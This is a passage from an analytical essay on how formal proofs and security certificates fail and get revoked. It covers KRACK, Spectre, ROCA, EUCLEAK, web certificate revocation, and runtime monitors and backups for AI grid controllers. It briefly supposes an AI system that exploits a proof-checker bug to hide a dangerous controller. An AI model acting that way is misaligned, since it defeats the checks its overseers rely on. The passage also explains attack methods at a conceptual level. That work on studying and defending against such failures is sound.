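*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

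The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess one message can calculate the other without learning the key. The 2005 theorem was still true, and researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, provided that nobody uses the same counter value twice with one key. But nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure in combination.

The flaw was in the standard, so practically every correct implementation had it. Windows and Apple's iOS 10 escaped the main attack only because they violated the standard by ignoring repeated copies of the third message, and they were still open to a related attack on broadcast traffic. Buying equipment from several independent manufacturers would have given little protection, because they all worked from the same standard.

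Repairing the standard was also difficult. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020), Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix, but the IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both fixes. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and some of the new attacks used a power-saving feature that seems unrelated to security.

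Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the KRACK attacks. It lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values, and it lets devices resend messages and go to sleep. The model reproduces the attacks when the fixes are left out, and Cremers and colleagues proved that the right fixes keep the keys secret. This took about a year of one person's work, which is little for a protocol that billions of devices depend on. This favours improving models over giving up on proofs, but the better model came only after someone had found the attack.

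### Spectre and simpler processors

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use a feature of nearly all fast processors. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

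Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before it reads the entry there. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed, and then requests a position far outside the list. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte at that position and uses its value to choose another memory location to load. It then detects the wrong prediction and discards the results, but the loaded location stays in the cache. The attacker learns the byte by measuring which of 256 possible locations now loads fastest.

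Someone could have proved that this program never reads outside its list, and the proof would have been correct in a model where the processor carries out instructions one after another. The proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel that is among the most thoroughly verified programs, used a processor model without this guessing. Its developers had openly excluded timing leaks from their proof of confidentiality, so Spectre refuted none of their theorems, but it did show how much the exclusion could matter.

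No other case here involved such a widely shared assumption. Intel, AMD and Arm processors were all vulnerable to some form of Spectre, so two verified programs with nothing else in common could leak secrets for the same reason. A second proof in another logic would not have helped if both proofs used the usual simplified model of the processor. Researchers have since built models that include some kinds of guessing, but engineers keep adding new shortcuts to processors, and each model covers only the shortcuts its makers know about.

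### A verified compression program

A test from 2026 shows the difference between a missing specification and a fault in shared software. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes how the Lean developer Kim Morrison used Anthropic's Claude Code to produce lean-zip, a file compression program, in about two months. The program's main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gibibyte returns the original exactly.

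The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing could not establish this for every possible input, but the theorem has limits. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it, so the project also needed theorems about the compression format. The main theorem also doesn't cover decompression of data that the program didn't compress itself, which is what an attacker would send.

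In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had a Claude agent, which did not know the code had been verified, attack it. In about 19 hours, the agent's fuzzers ran the program 105 million times and found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable for a type of software with a long history of such faults.

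However, the agent found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives. Before unpacking an archive, lean-zip reads a header that gives the size of the compressed data. It tried to reserve that much memory without checking that the file was that large, so a 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash it. Morrison's project had no theorems about this code, so the bug violated no specification. This bug affected only lean-zip and programs built on it.

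The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra space for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than would fit. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program.

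Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. It could affect any Lean program that let an outsider choose how many bytes to read, whatever its developers had proved. Some readers objected to the article's title because all the proved code was correct. That is enough for a mathematician, but a grid operator runs the whole program, including the runtime.

The four cases support the critics' view of where mistakes survive in verified systems. They also show that verification works well within its limits, since nobody found an error in a proved protocol or in lean-zip's compression code. The damage spread further when more systems shared the faulty assumption. Only one project relied on the assumption about the ZIP header, but every Lean 4 program relied on the one about the runtime, and most of the world's Wi-Fi devices relied on the one about the handshake.

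### The defenders' reply

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI agree that a proof is only as good as its model, but deny that the model has to be exact. It can deliberately over-approximate, allowing everything that can really happen and some things that can't. A proof that covers everything such a model allows also covers all real behaviour. One defender's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise.

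This answers the objection that nobody can measure the world in enough detail. The grid model already gives only a range for a factory's demand, and engineers can do the same for a generator's starting temperature or response time, say from two to six seconds. Similarly, a model that let the network lose or duplicate any message would have prevented Chapar's network bug, because Chapar's developers could not have completed their proof without making the program handle both.

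The more an over-approximate model allows, the fewer controllers can pass, and those that do may waste money on reserves. A defender of guaranteed safe AI concedes a similar drawback in DNA synthesis. A machine could refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, instead of simulating a whole human body, but this would also block some useful gene therapies.

The same defender does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because nobody can specify safety for open-ended conversation. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates because scientists understand them well. This position considerably narrows the disagreement with Hatfield-Dodds.

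Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a probability distribution over several models when engineers can't decide between them. Suppose engineers give 99% probability to a model in which the controller violates its specification once in ten million days, and 1% to a model in which it does so once in 10,000 days. The overall risk per day is 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.1 in a million. This is slightly above a limit of one in a million, and about nine tenths of the risk comes from the model the engineers think unlikely. To meet the limit, they would have to make the controller safer in that model or find evidence against the model.

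A distribution can only include models that a person or program has constructed. Before 2018, few people would have given any probability to a processor model in which discarded instructions leak secrets.

Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately damaging a program and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code. In one of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed 18 attempts on average to disable the protection against repeated requests without causing verification to fail, but in another it needed about 8,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two of them differ. Either method could have exposed IronFleet's omission, but someone would still have to decide whether the difference matters.

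Runtime monitors add a further safeguard. If a generator takes eight seconds to respond when the model allows at most six, the monitor detects the mismatch and a simpler backup controller takes over. In one version, the black-box simplex architecture, the system checks before each step only that the backup could still bring the grid to safety afterwards, and switches to the backup at once if it couldn't. The advanced controller therefore doesn't need a proof covering everything it might do, and the proof has to look only a couple of steps ahead.

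The proof holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor checks that condition as the system runs. One critic replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed".

### How long a guarantee lasts

The defenders' last proposal is to certify a system for a short period. The (1 − ε)ⁿ rule introduced earlier shows why this might help. The world model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right then, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε again, and so on, so each extra step multiplies the guaranteed minimum by 1 − ε. The controller's actual chance of meeting its specification may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to a violation. With the same five-minute steps and ε of one in 100,000 as before, the minimum falls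 as follows:

| Period | Steps | Minimum probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12 | 99.99% |
| One day | 288 | 99.7% |
| Thirty days | 8,640 | 91.7% |
| One year | 105,120 | 35% |

A one-day certificate therefore gives a far stronger guarantee than a one-year certificate. But renewing a one-day certificate 365 times without checking anything new brings the probability for the year back to 35%. Short certificates help only if each renewal uses recent measurements to check whether the model still fits, or if the system stops when it fails the check. Without such checks, a 99% guarantee for a whole year would require an ε of about one in ten million, and it is hard to see how engineers could measure an ε that small.

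The formula suits errors that come and go, such as an unusual gust of wind, but it describes permanent omissions poorly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, and it is otherwise perfect. The probability that the model is right is then 95% in the first five minutes and still 95% after a year, so a certificate that covers a shorter period is no more reliable. WPA2, for example, already had its flaw on the first day, before Vanhoef and Piessens found the attack.

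Permanent omissions are also the errors that systems share. If 200 controllers have independent errors at a rate of one in 100,000 per step, the model will fail in about four of them a week, and operators can deal with those one at a time. If the controllers instead share a model with a 5% chance of a permanent omission, either all 200 have the problem or none do.

### Shared blind spots and simultaneous fallback

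A monitor is most useful against an omission if it measures something the model leaves out. Engineers who build the monitor from the model will probably have it check the quantities in the model. If these include frequency and voltage but not temperature, the monitor will report no problem while a transformer overheats. A monitor that checked Wi-Fi traffic against the WPA2 standard would also have missed KRACK, because the standard allowed the router to resend its third message.

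A separate team could design the monitor and give it sensors that the controller's model doesn't use, such as thermometers on the transformers. But Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that monitors, simulators and safety arguments may each be built on a different interpretation of uncertainty or acceptable risk. If the monitor's limits are looser than the proof's, the controller can leave the conditions that the proof covers without setting off an alarm. If they are tighter, the backup will keep taking over unnecessarily.

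Models learned from data may wrongly predict the effects of the controller's own actions. Zou stresses that predicting what usually happens differs from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. For example, grid operators start reserve generators when they expect trouble, so a model trained on past records might associate those generators with trouble and predict that starting them makes things worse. Its predictions could match the measurements for years, and a monitor would find nothing wrong until a new controller began to act differently from the operators.

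The backup needs a model too, since someone has to show that it can bring the system to safety. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend giving the backup a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This is good advice because the backup takes over when the main assumptions have failed. A backup that relies on the same wrong estimate of how fast generators respond could fail along with the controller it replaces.

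Even a perfect monitor can cause trouble when many systems share a model. Suppose a heatwave pushes demand beyond the range that the model allows. All 200 monitors could detect this within minutes, and all 200 backups would take over. If each backup holds 50 megawatts of battery power in reserve, the grid can manage without the power from one region, but 200 regions together withdraw 10,000 megawatts, about the output of ten large power stations, when demand is highest. Each backup might have a valid proof that it can recover its own region, but only if the neighbouring regions are operating normally, which they aren't when every region has switched to its backup.

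The authority could require a proof that the grid stays within its limits when every controller that shares a model switches to its backup at the same time. Such a proof is much harder than certifying the controllers one by one, because it requires a model of the whole grid. Operators could instead set their monitors to respond at different times, so that the backups take over gradually. But some controllers would then keep running for a while on a model already known to be wrong.

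## How security certificates are maintained and withdrawn

Monitors and backups may limit the harm when a shared component turns out to be flawed, but an authority still has to decide what happens to the certificates that depend on it. In IT security certification, an authority can withdraw a product's certificate, but this does not by itself force anyone to repair the product or stop using it. Security certifiers also have to deal with products that change every few months.

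### Maintenance, re-evaluation and reassessment

A Common Criteria certificate covers one exact version of a product, so even a small patch creates an uncertified version. Repeating the evaluation after every patch would be impractical. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

The countries that recognise one another's certificates share a procedure called assurance continuity. Their development board, the CCDB, issued the current version, 3.1, in February 2024. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024) is the Japanese edition of that version.

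The developer first writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change and identifies the evidence it affects from the original evaluation, such as design documents, tests or the analysis of vulnerabilities. The developer then updates that evidence and assesses whether the product still deserves the same confidence. The national authority reviews the report and classifies the changes as minor or major. This classification depends on how the changes affect the product's assurance rather than on their size, so a large patch may be minor and a tiny one major.

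Minor changes go through maintenance. The authority adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short report, but doesn't issue a new certificate. The old certificate then covers both versions. A laboratory gets involved only if the developer has changed how it develops or delivers the product, or how it handles flaws. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, so IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, asks developers to check the total difference from the version originally certified.

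Major changes require re-evaluation by an independent laboratory, which reuses earlier results for unchanged parts. The authority then issues a new certificate. The old certificate still applies to the old version, so a customer who hasn't upgraded may have a certified product with a flaw that the new version fixes.

Bug fixes can fall into either class. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), an earlier English version of the procedure, explains that nobody can predict in general how much a fix will affect a product or its assurance. In one case, the US scheme, CCEVS, accepted fixes for "defects or vulnerabilities" in CertAgent, a program for issuing digital certificates, as minor changes.

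Reassessment is for a product that has stayed the same while attacks have improved. The laboratory that did the original evaluation updates its vulnerability analysis and may attack the product again. Maintenance doesn't do this, so a product can have a recent entry in the listing and a vulnerability analysis that is several years old. What happens to the certificate depends partly on whether the company that requested the reassessment agrees to publish the report:

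| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| Product passes | Certificate extended | No change |
| Product fails | Certificate stays valid, but the level of resistance reached becomes public | Certificate no longer valid and moved to the archive |

So a product can fail its reassessment and still keep its certificate. This is defensible, because customers can find out how well the product still resists attack. But anyone who checks only whether the certificate is valid will miss the failure.

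A company that expects its product to fail also has little reason to request a reassessment. National authorities can add stricter rules. In its certification report for an Infineon smartcard chip, the German authority BSI (2025) requires the certificate's owner to report vulnerabilities immediately and reserves the right to revoke the certificate. If other certified products build on the chip, BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the German and Dutch authorities require a re-evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain of layered products every 18 months.

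### The European rules

The European Union has made much of this binding through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EUCC scheme. EUCC is based on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. Certificates normally last at most five years. Their holders must have a way to receive vulnerability reports and must analyse how each vulnerability affects the certified product. If a vulnerability probably means that the product no longer meets the requirements, the holder must report this to the certification body and propose a remedy.

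When a product fails to meet the requirements, the certification body gives the holder up to 30 days to propose a correction. It can also suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. A suspended certificate formally remains valid, but the holder must tell customers about the suspension and the reasons for it. If the holder doesn't propose an adequate correction, the certification body must suspend or withdraw the certificate.

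The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) then tightened the rules on changes and reassessment. It gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so a repair like this should go through re-evaluation. If a product fails reassessment, the certification body should withdraw its certificate, whether or not anyone publishes the report. The body may issue a new certificate with a different scope, which could exclude the function that failed.

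Under stricter treatment of repairs, customers must choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate while the laboratory examines the repaired product. A rule requiring certified products would push them towards the vulnerable version. EUCC allows evaluators to assess a developer's patching procedure in advance, which should shorten the wait.

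The 2025 regulation also applies the reassessment rules to protection profiles. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product, such as passports or payment terminals, which makes it the nearest equivalent to an accredited safety specification. A certification body can therefore withdraw the certificate of a flawed profile. But the regulation doesn't specify what then happens to the products certified against that profile, which would be the main question for a specification shared by 200 grid controllers.

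### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

In 2017, researchers found that Infineon's software library generated weak cryptographic keys. This flaw, known as ROCA, affected the smartcard chip that 77 certified products depend on.

The flaw affected keys for RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are large secret primes. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from *N*. To find primes quickly, Infineon's library considered only numbers of the form

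*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are random. This left far fewer possibilities than a free choice of primes. The researchers estimated that an attacker could break a common 2048-bit key with at most about 140 years of processor time. Spread over many rented computers, that would cost tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a properly generated key of that length was out of reach.

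The same pattern made weak keys easy to recognise. If *q* has the same form, with exponent *b*, then dividing *N* by *M* leaves the same remainder as dividing 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ by *M*. This is almost never true of an ordinary key. Anyone could therefore test a public key in moments without knowing which chip had produced it, so the affected cards were much easier to find.

Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with the flaw. Estonians use these cards to sign contracts and log in to public services, and each card carries digital certificates that link its keys to its owner. These digital certificates are different from the Common Criteria certificate, which describes the product.

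Researchers alerted the Estonian authorities on 30 August 2017, and the government announced the problem on 5 September. It first closed the public database of keys, which made an attack harder, and left the cards working while engineers prepared an update. On the night of 3 November, about nine weeks after the warning, it suspended the certificates on all affected cards whose owners had not yet updated them. The authorities gave priority to people who needed the cards for work, such as doctors.

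The update, which many people could install from home, switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, which the chips already supported. By the end of March 2018, Estonians had updated nearly 500,000 cards, and the authorities then revoked the certificates on the rest. The recovery depended on the chips already supporting a second method, since replacing 760,000 cards would have taken far longer.

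### EUCLEAK and eighty evaluations

Infineon's elliptic-curve code had a separate flaw. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how an attacker can extract the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, after a few minutes of measurements. The attacker has to open the device and hold a probe over the chip, so the attack is much less convenient than ROCA.

To sign a message, the chip chooses a random number *k* that it must use only once and calculates

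*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is a number calculated from the message, *d* is the secret key, *r* is a public part of the signature that depends on *k*, and *n* is a fixed public number. Rearranging this gives *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*, so an attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the secret key.

The time Infineon's code took to calculate *k*⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved, and the probe detected the differences. The code first multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but that number was so short that a computer could try every possibility.

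The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Roche's figures for four families of Infineon chips add up to 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports. Even if each evaluation had only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%.

The 80 evaluations were not independent, however, so counting them overstates the protection they gave, as with Knight and Leveson's missile programs. A re-evaluation reuses earlier results for unchanged parts, so in many of the 80 the evaluators may not have examined this code afresh. Evaluators may also have shared a belief that it was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 academic paper in which the underlying algorithm was considered safe because nobody had published an attack on it.

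On 19 April 2024, Roche told Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the French and German authorities about the attack. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware on 6 May. A YubiKey's firmware cannot be updated after sale, so the new version helped only new buyers. Infineon had a working fix by late July, and Roche published the attack on 3 September.

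According to Roche, nobody can update the library in chips already in use in the vast majority of cases. Roche still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because they protect against fake login pages, which are far more common than attacks with a probe. Other safeguards also limit the damage. For example, a website can compare a counter in the device with the last value it received, and lock the account if the comparison suggests that the device has been copied.

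BSI responded in 2024 by issuing three new certificates for Infineon trusted platform modules repaired with updated software. These chips protect keys and the start-up process in many computers. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports the new certificates but mentions no withdrawals. BSI told heise online that it was still analysing other products and that some might need "risk management" instead of an update. It had already found that the German identity card was not vulnerable. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) is the seventh version of the certificate for a chip family on Roche's list.

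New certificates help people buying chips but do not fix the chips already in passports, cars and digital currency wallets, which Roche lists as potentially vulnerable.

### Finding the dependants

Before an authority can act on a flawed component, it has to know which products contain it, and in both cases this was difficult to establish. Roche concluded that a small company could not compile a complete list of affected systems. Manufacturers further down the supply chain had to investigate for themselves. One of them, Swissbit, published *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) to tell customers that its iShield login keys needed newer firmware.

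The certification documents contain much of the necessary information, but it is awkward to extract. *sec-certs* describes a program that downloads the documents for every Common Criteria product, 10,712 PDF files at the time, and searches them with 472 text patterns. The program links a certificate to a published vulnerability only if the vendor is the same, the version numbers are compatible and the product names are similar. When experts checked a sample of the proposed links, nearly 90% were correct. Looser rules would catch more affected products but also raise more false alarms.

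This method depends on how people name the vulnerability. The public database entry for EUCLEAK describes it as a flaw in Yubico's products and adds only that other uses of Infineon's library may be affected. A search by vendor and product name would therefore tend to miss Infineon's own chips. NinjaLab, Roche's company, asked for a separate entry. The organisation in charge refused, and NinjaLab then asked for a better description.

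References between certificates offer another way to find dependent products. Suppose a passport application runs on an operating system that runs on a chip. If each certificate includes a reference to the one below it, a program can trace the references from the chip up to the passport application. Janovsky and colleagues found 2,712 references this way. The ten products with the most dependants together affected 196 others, and by late 2023 the average smartcard relied on nearly two other certified products.

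The hard part is interpreting a reference, which may show that one product contains another or only that one replaced the other. Two researchers independently read the documents for 400 references. They agreed on this distinction in 94% of cases, but in only 82% when choosing among five narrower categories. Six references were irrelevant, for example because of a typing error.

Small error rates also accumulate along a chain. With 90% accuracy per link and independent errors, Janovsky and colleagues' program would get a three-link chain entirely right only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The program also can't find a dependency that no document mentions, or a product that nobody has certified.

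These problems come from having to reconstruct dependencies from prose afterwards. An authority could require each certificate to list its components and their exact versions in machine-readable form. Finding the affected certificates would then take seconds, although the authority would still have to determine which of those products use the faulty function.

### Revocation within 24 hours on the web

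Websites use another kind of certificate, and the rules for it require much faster action. A web certificate confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts them if the issuer is on its approved list. Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in a group called the CA/Browser Forum.

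An issuer must revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours if it learns that someone has stolen the site's key, or that its own check of who controls the domain was unreliable. For many other faults the limit is five days. These deadlines are feasible because, to replace a certificate, the issuer only has to check control of the domain again, which a computer can do in seconds. A Common Criteria laboratory may need months to repeat an evaluation.

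In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, found that it had been checking some domains incorrectly for almost five years. In one type of check, DigiCert gives the customer a random code, and the customer proves control of the domain by adding a record with that code to the domain's settings. The code should start with an underscore, which ordinary website names can't contain, so that the record can't be confused with a real website's name. Since August 2019, part of DigiCert's system had left out the underscore.

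The mistake affected only about 0.4% of the relevant domain checks, but 83,267 certificates, belonging to 6,807 customers, relied on those checks. DigiCert considered the chance of an actual mix-up negligible. The rules make no exception for negligible risks, so on 29 July DigiCert gave customers 24 hours to replace their certificates.

Alegeus Technologies, which runs payment systems for health benefits in the United States, went to court, arguing that it could not replace the certificates for its roughly 70 affected websites in time. On 30 July a federal court in Utah issued a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days. Industry rules require customers to accept in their contracts that an issuer may revoke certificates immediately, but this did not prevent the order.

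Operators of hospitals, telecommunications networks and other essential services also asked for more time. DigiCert agreed to delay revocation in exceptional cases until 3 August, which broke the 24-hour rule.

The customers had a reasonable case, because hardly any of the websites were unsafe even though their certificates were void. Cutting off a payment system for patients would probably have done more harm than leaving its certificates in place for a week. But an issuer that grants exceptions whenever customers object will find it hard to enforce the deadline when the danger is real.

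Issuers are also sometimes reluctant to revoke certificates. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, found a bug in its checks that affected about three million certificates. By the revocation deadline, it and its users had replaced about 1.7 million. Let's Encrypt left more than a million of the others in place because revoking them would have disrupted too many websites.

The people who could replace their certificates quickly were mostly those who had automated the process. This is one reason the industry is shortening certificate lifetimes, which forces website operators to automate renewal. The maximum lifetime was 398 days in 2024, fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029. Short lifetimes also help because browsers reject expired certificates but don't reliably check for revoked ones.

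Browser makers can remove an issuer from their approved lists if it repeatedly breaks the rules. Google decided to do this to Entrust in June 2024, after a series of failures including late revocations. Its Chrome browser stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that November but continued to accept older ones until they expired. Google had lost confidence in how Entrust was run, but it could keep accepting the older certificates because it had no evidence that they were false. Accepting old certificates would be much riskier if an issuer's signing key had been stolen, because the thief could create false ones with earlier dates.

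## Revoking and renewing proofs for AI systems

Renewing an AI system's safety certificate could take hours or most of a year, depending on which shared component is wrong. The incidents below all involve 200 certified grid controllers that share one checker, one specification and one world model.

### A bug in the checker

Someone tells the authority in confidence that the checker accepts a proof of False. The authority reproduces the bug, identifies the affected versions and stops accepting new certificates from them, because anyone who learns of the bug could use it to certify an unsafe controller. The 200 existing certificates are now in doubt.

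The repair may be quick. Lean's developers had a fix for bug 14576 an hour after the report. The authority should still ask other experts to review the repair and test it on a collection of known false proofs, since a hurried patch can leave a variant of the exploit working. The authority then runs all 200 stored proofs through the repaired checker.

Most proofs would probably pass a recheck, which would restore their certificates without any change to the controllers. If the checker rejects a proof, the authority has to find out why. The AI system that wrote the proof may have exploited the bug, or the proof may be sound except for one easily rewritten step that relies on the faulty feature. Either way, the operator needs a new proof, and until one exists the authority has no proof that the controller is safe.

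A checker can also decline a valid proof. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the checker kiota declined a valid proof named navier-stokes-euler after about seven minutes. The authority could send proofs like this to a second checker.

The arena's timings give a rough idea of the work involved. Kiota checks Lean's Mathlib library in about 37 minutes with 6.3 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. If each certificate took that long, one computer would check all 200 in about five days, and 20 computers would need about six hours. Certificates that share a world model would also share many theorems about it, which the checker could check just once. If those theorems took 30 of the 37 minutes, one computer would finish in about a day.

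At these speeds, rechecking everything after each bug is practical even if bugs are frequent. With three bugs a year, roughly Rocq's rate, rechecking would take one computer about fifteen days a year.

### Why proofs about AI systems may take longer to check

Mathlib may be a poor guide, because its proofs mostly follow arguments that people can read. A proof about a neural network may instead consist of an enormous number of routine cases. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. If the permitted inputs to the network can make a unit's input either positive or negative, the proof may have to handle each possibility separately, so *n* such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. At a thousandth of a second per case, checking all 2ⁿ cases would take about 17 minutes for 20 units, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

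Good verifiers avoid most of this splitting by calculating bounds. The cases are also independent, so a thousand computers could check the 12-day proof in about 18 minutes. But the checking time depends so heavily on the neural network that an authority would have to measure it for each certificate, most obviously when the checker first accepts the proof.

Some systems would have no stored proof to recheck. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of the maximum probability of harm that approaches a correct value with more computation. Most neural-network verifiers report a result without a proof. If someone found a bug in the program that produced such a result, the authority would have to repeat the whole calculation, which could take as long as the original.

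### An omission in the specification

In the second incident the checker works correctly, but a transformer burns out and engineers realise that the specification sets no limit on transformer temperature. Rerunning the stored proofs would not help, because all 200 are valid and would pass again.

The authority first has to write the missing requirement. People may disagree about how hot a transformer should be allowed to get, for how long and with what probability, and a correction written in a hurry could leave out something else. The world model may also lack equations for how transformers heat up. If so, engineers have to add them and have the model audited again. Work on new proofs can start only after these steps are finished.

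Some of the old work may still be useful. If *S* is the old specification and *T* is the new temperature requirement, then

P(violating *S* or *T*) ≤ P(violating *S*) + P(violating *T*)

An operator can therefore keep the old proof about *S* and add a proof about *T*. If each proof gives a limit of one in a million per day, together they give a limit of two in a million. If an authority requires one in a million overall, the operator needs a tighter proof for one or both parts. The old proof stops being useful if the enlarged world model changes something it relied on, for example by including the possibility that a hot transformer might disconnect itself and send its power through other lines.

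An old proof remains valid without changes after a correction only if the new model allows nothing that the old one excluded and the new specification adds no requirements. For example, if the model had allowed generators to respond in two to six seconds and measurements showed that they respond in two to four, every certificate would still hold. Corrections made after an accident will usually expand what the model allows or add requirements to the specification.

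Finding a new proof is much less predictable than rechecking an old one. The search may fail because the problem is too hard or because no proof exists. Some of the 200 controllers may actually overheat their transformers. Engineers would have to retrain or redesign those controllers, and a redesigned controller also needs a new proof about frequency.

### A world model that has become wrong

A world model can be accurate when the authority approves it and wrong two years later. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, which would undermine safety estimates based on earlier driving. They recommend assuming that powerful AI systems will create new situations. On the grid, owners of home batteries might learn to predict the controllers and all start charging at the same time, which could push demand beyond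 the range that the model allows.

The authority has to find out when the model stopped fitting and in which regions, so it needs measurements from all 200 operators. Engineers then rebuild the model and test it against data they did not use to build it. After a new audit, the operators have to redo the proof for every controller, and some controllers that were safe within the old range of demand will fail in the wider one.

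The authority also has to check whether anyone has already been harmed, since the controllers may have been operating outside the conditions of their proofs for months. Operating records can help. In a year, 200 controllers run for 73,000 controller-days. If each has at most a one-in-a-million chance per day of leaving its frequency band, the expected number of departures is at most 0.073. If the departures are independent, the chance of three or more is at most about one in 16,000. Three departures in the records would therefore be strong evidence that the guarantee had failed, unless they had a common cause, such as a single storm.

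A year without any departure shows, with 95% confidence, only that departures occur less than about once in 24,000 controller-days. That bound is about 40 times the certified limit, so a clean record can't replace the proof. The records may also omit the quantity that went wrong, in which case investigators would have to check other sources, such as transformer repair bills or complaints about damaged machinery.

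### Stopping the controllers or letting them run

While this work goes on, the authority can suspend the certificates and make every operator switch to a backup controller, or let the controllers run under limits. These might require larger reserves or lower transformer loads, and forbid changes to the controllers. Suspension may not be the safer choice, because a simultaneous switch to backups could itself cause a blackout.

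Suppose the flaw has left 10 controllers unsafe, each with a 0.1% chance per day of causing a serious accident, so the expected number of accidents is 0.01 per day. Suppose also that limits on operation cut this to 0.001 per day, and that switching all 200 regions to backups at once has a 5% chance of causing an equally serious accident.

| Time until certificates are restored | Expected accidents without limits | Expected accidents with limits | Expected accidents if all stop at once |
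|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| 5 days | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10 weeks | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

On these figures, a checker bug that takes six hours to deal with is a poor reason to stop the controllers. If new proofs take ten weeks, stopping the controllers is slightly better than even running them under limits. Operators could do better than either option by moving to their backups a few regions at a time.

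The calculation assumes that the unsafe controllers fail by chance. But if the repaired checker rejects a proof and experts find that the proof exploited the bug, the AI system that produced it may have deliberately hidden a dangerous controller. The authority should then immediately stop that controller and any others from the same AI system. Stopping is also the easy choice when a pause does little harm, as with an AI system that designs new materials.

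Operators can sometimes return to an earlier version of the controller, but this works only if that version did not depend on the same flawed component.

The authority must also decide when to publish the flaw. Operators can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about, but publication also helps attackers. The danger from a checker bug is fairly easy to contain, because an attacker can exploit it only by getting a new proof accepted. Once the authority has stopped accepting proofs checked by the faulty versions and has rechecked the old ones, it can publish the details within days. Other users of the same checker also need a warning, and if the checker is open-source, the repair may reveal the bug.

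Harm from an omission in the specification or world model is harder to prevent. If the controllers ignore transformer temperature, someone who controls many large electrical loads could try to overheat transformers on purpose, and no change to the checker would stop them. This is a reason to tell operators privately and impose limits before announcing the details. But the secrecy needs a fixed end date, because an authority that approved a flawed model has an incentive to delay the announcement.

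### What an authority needs beforehand

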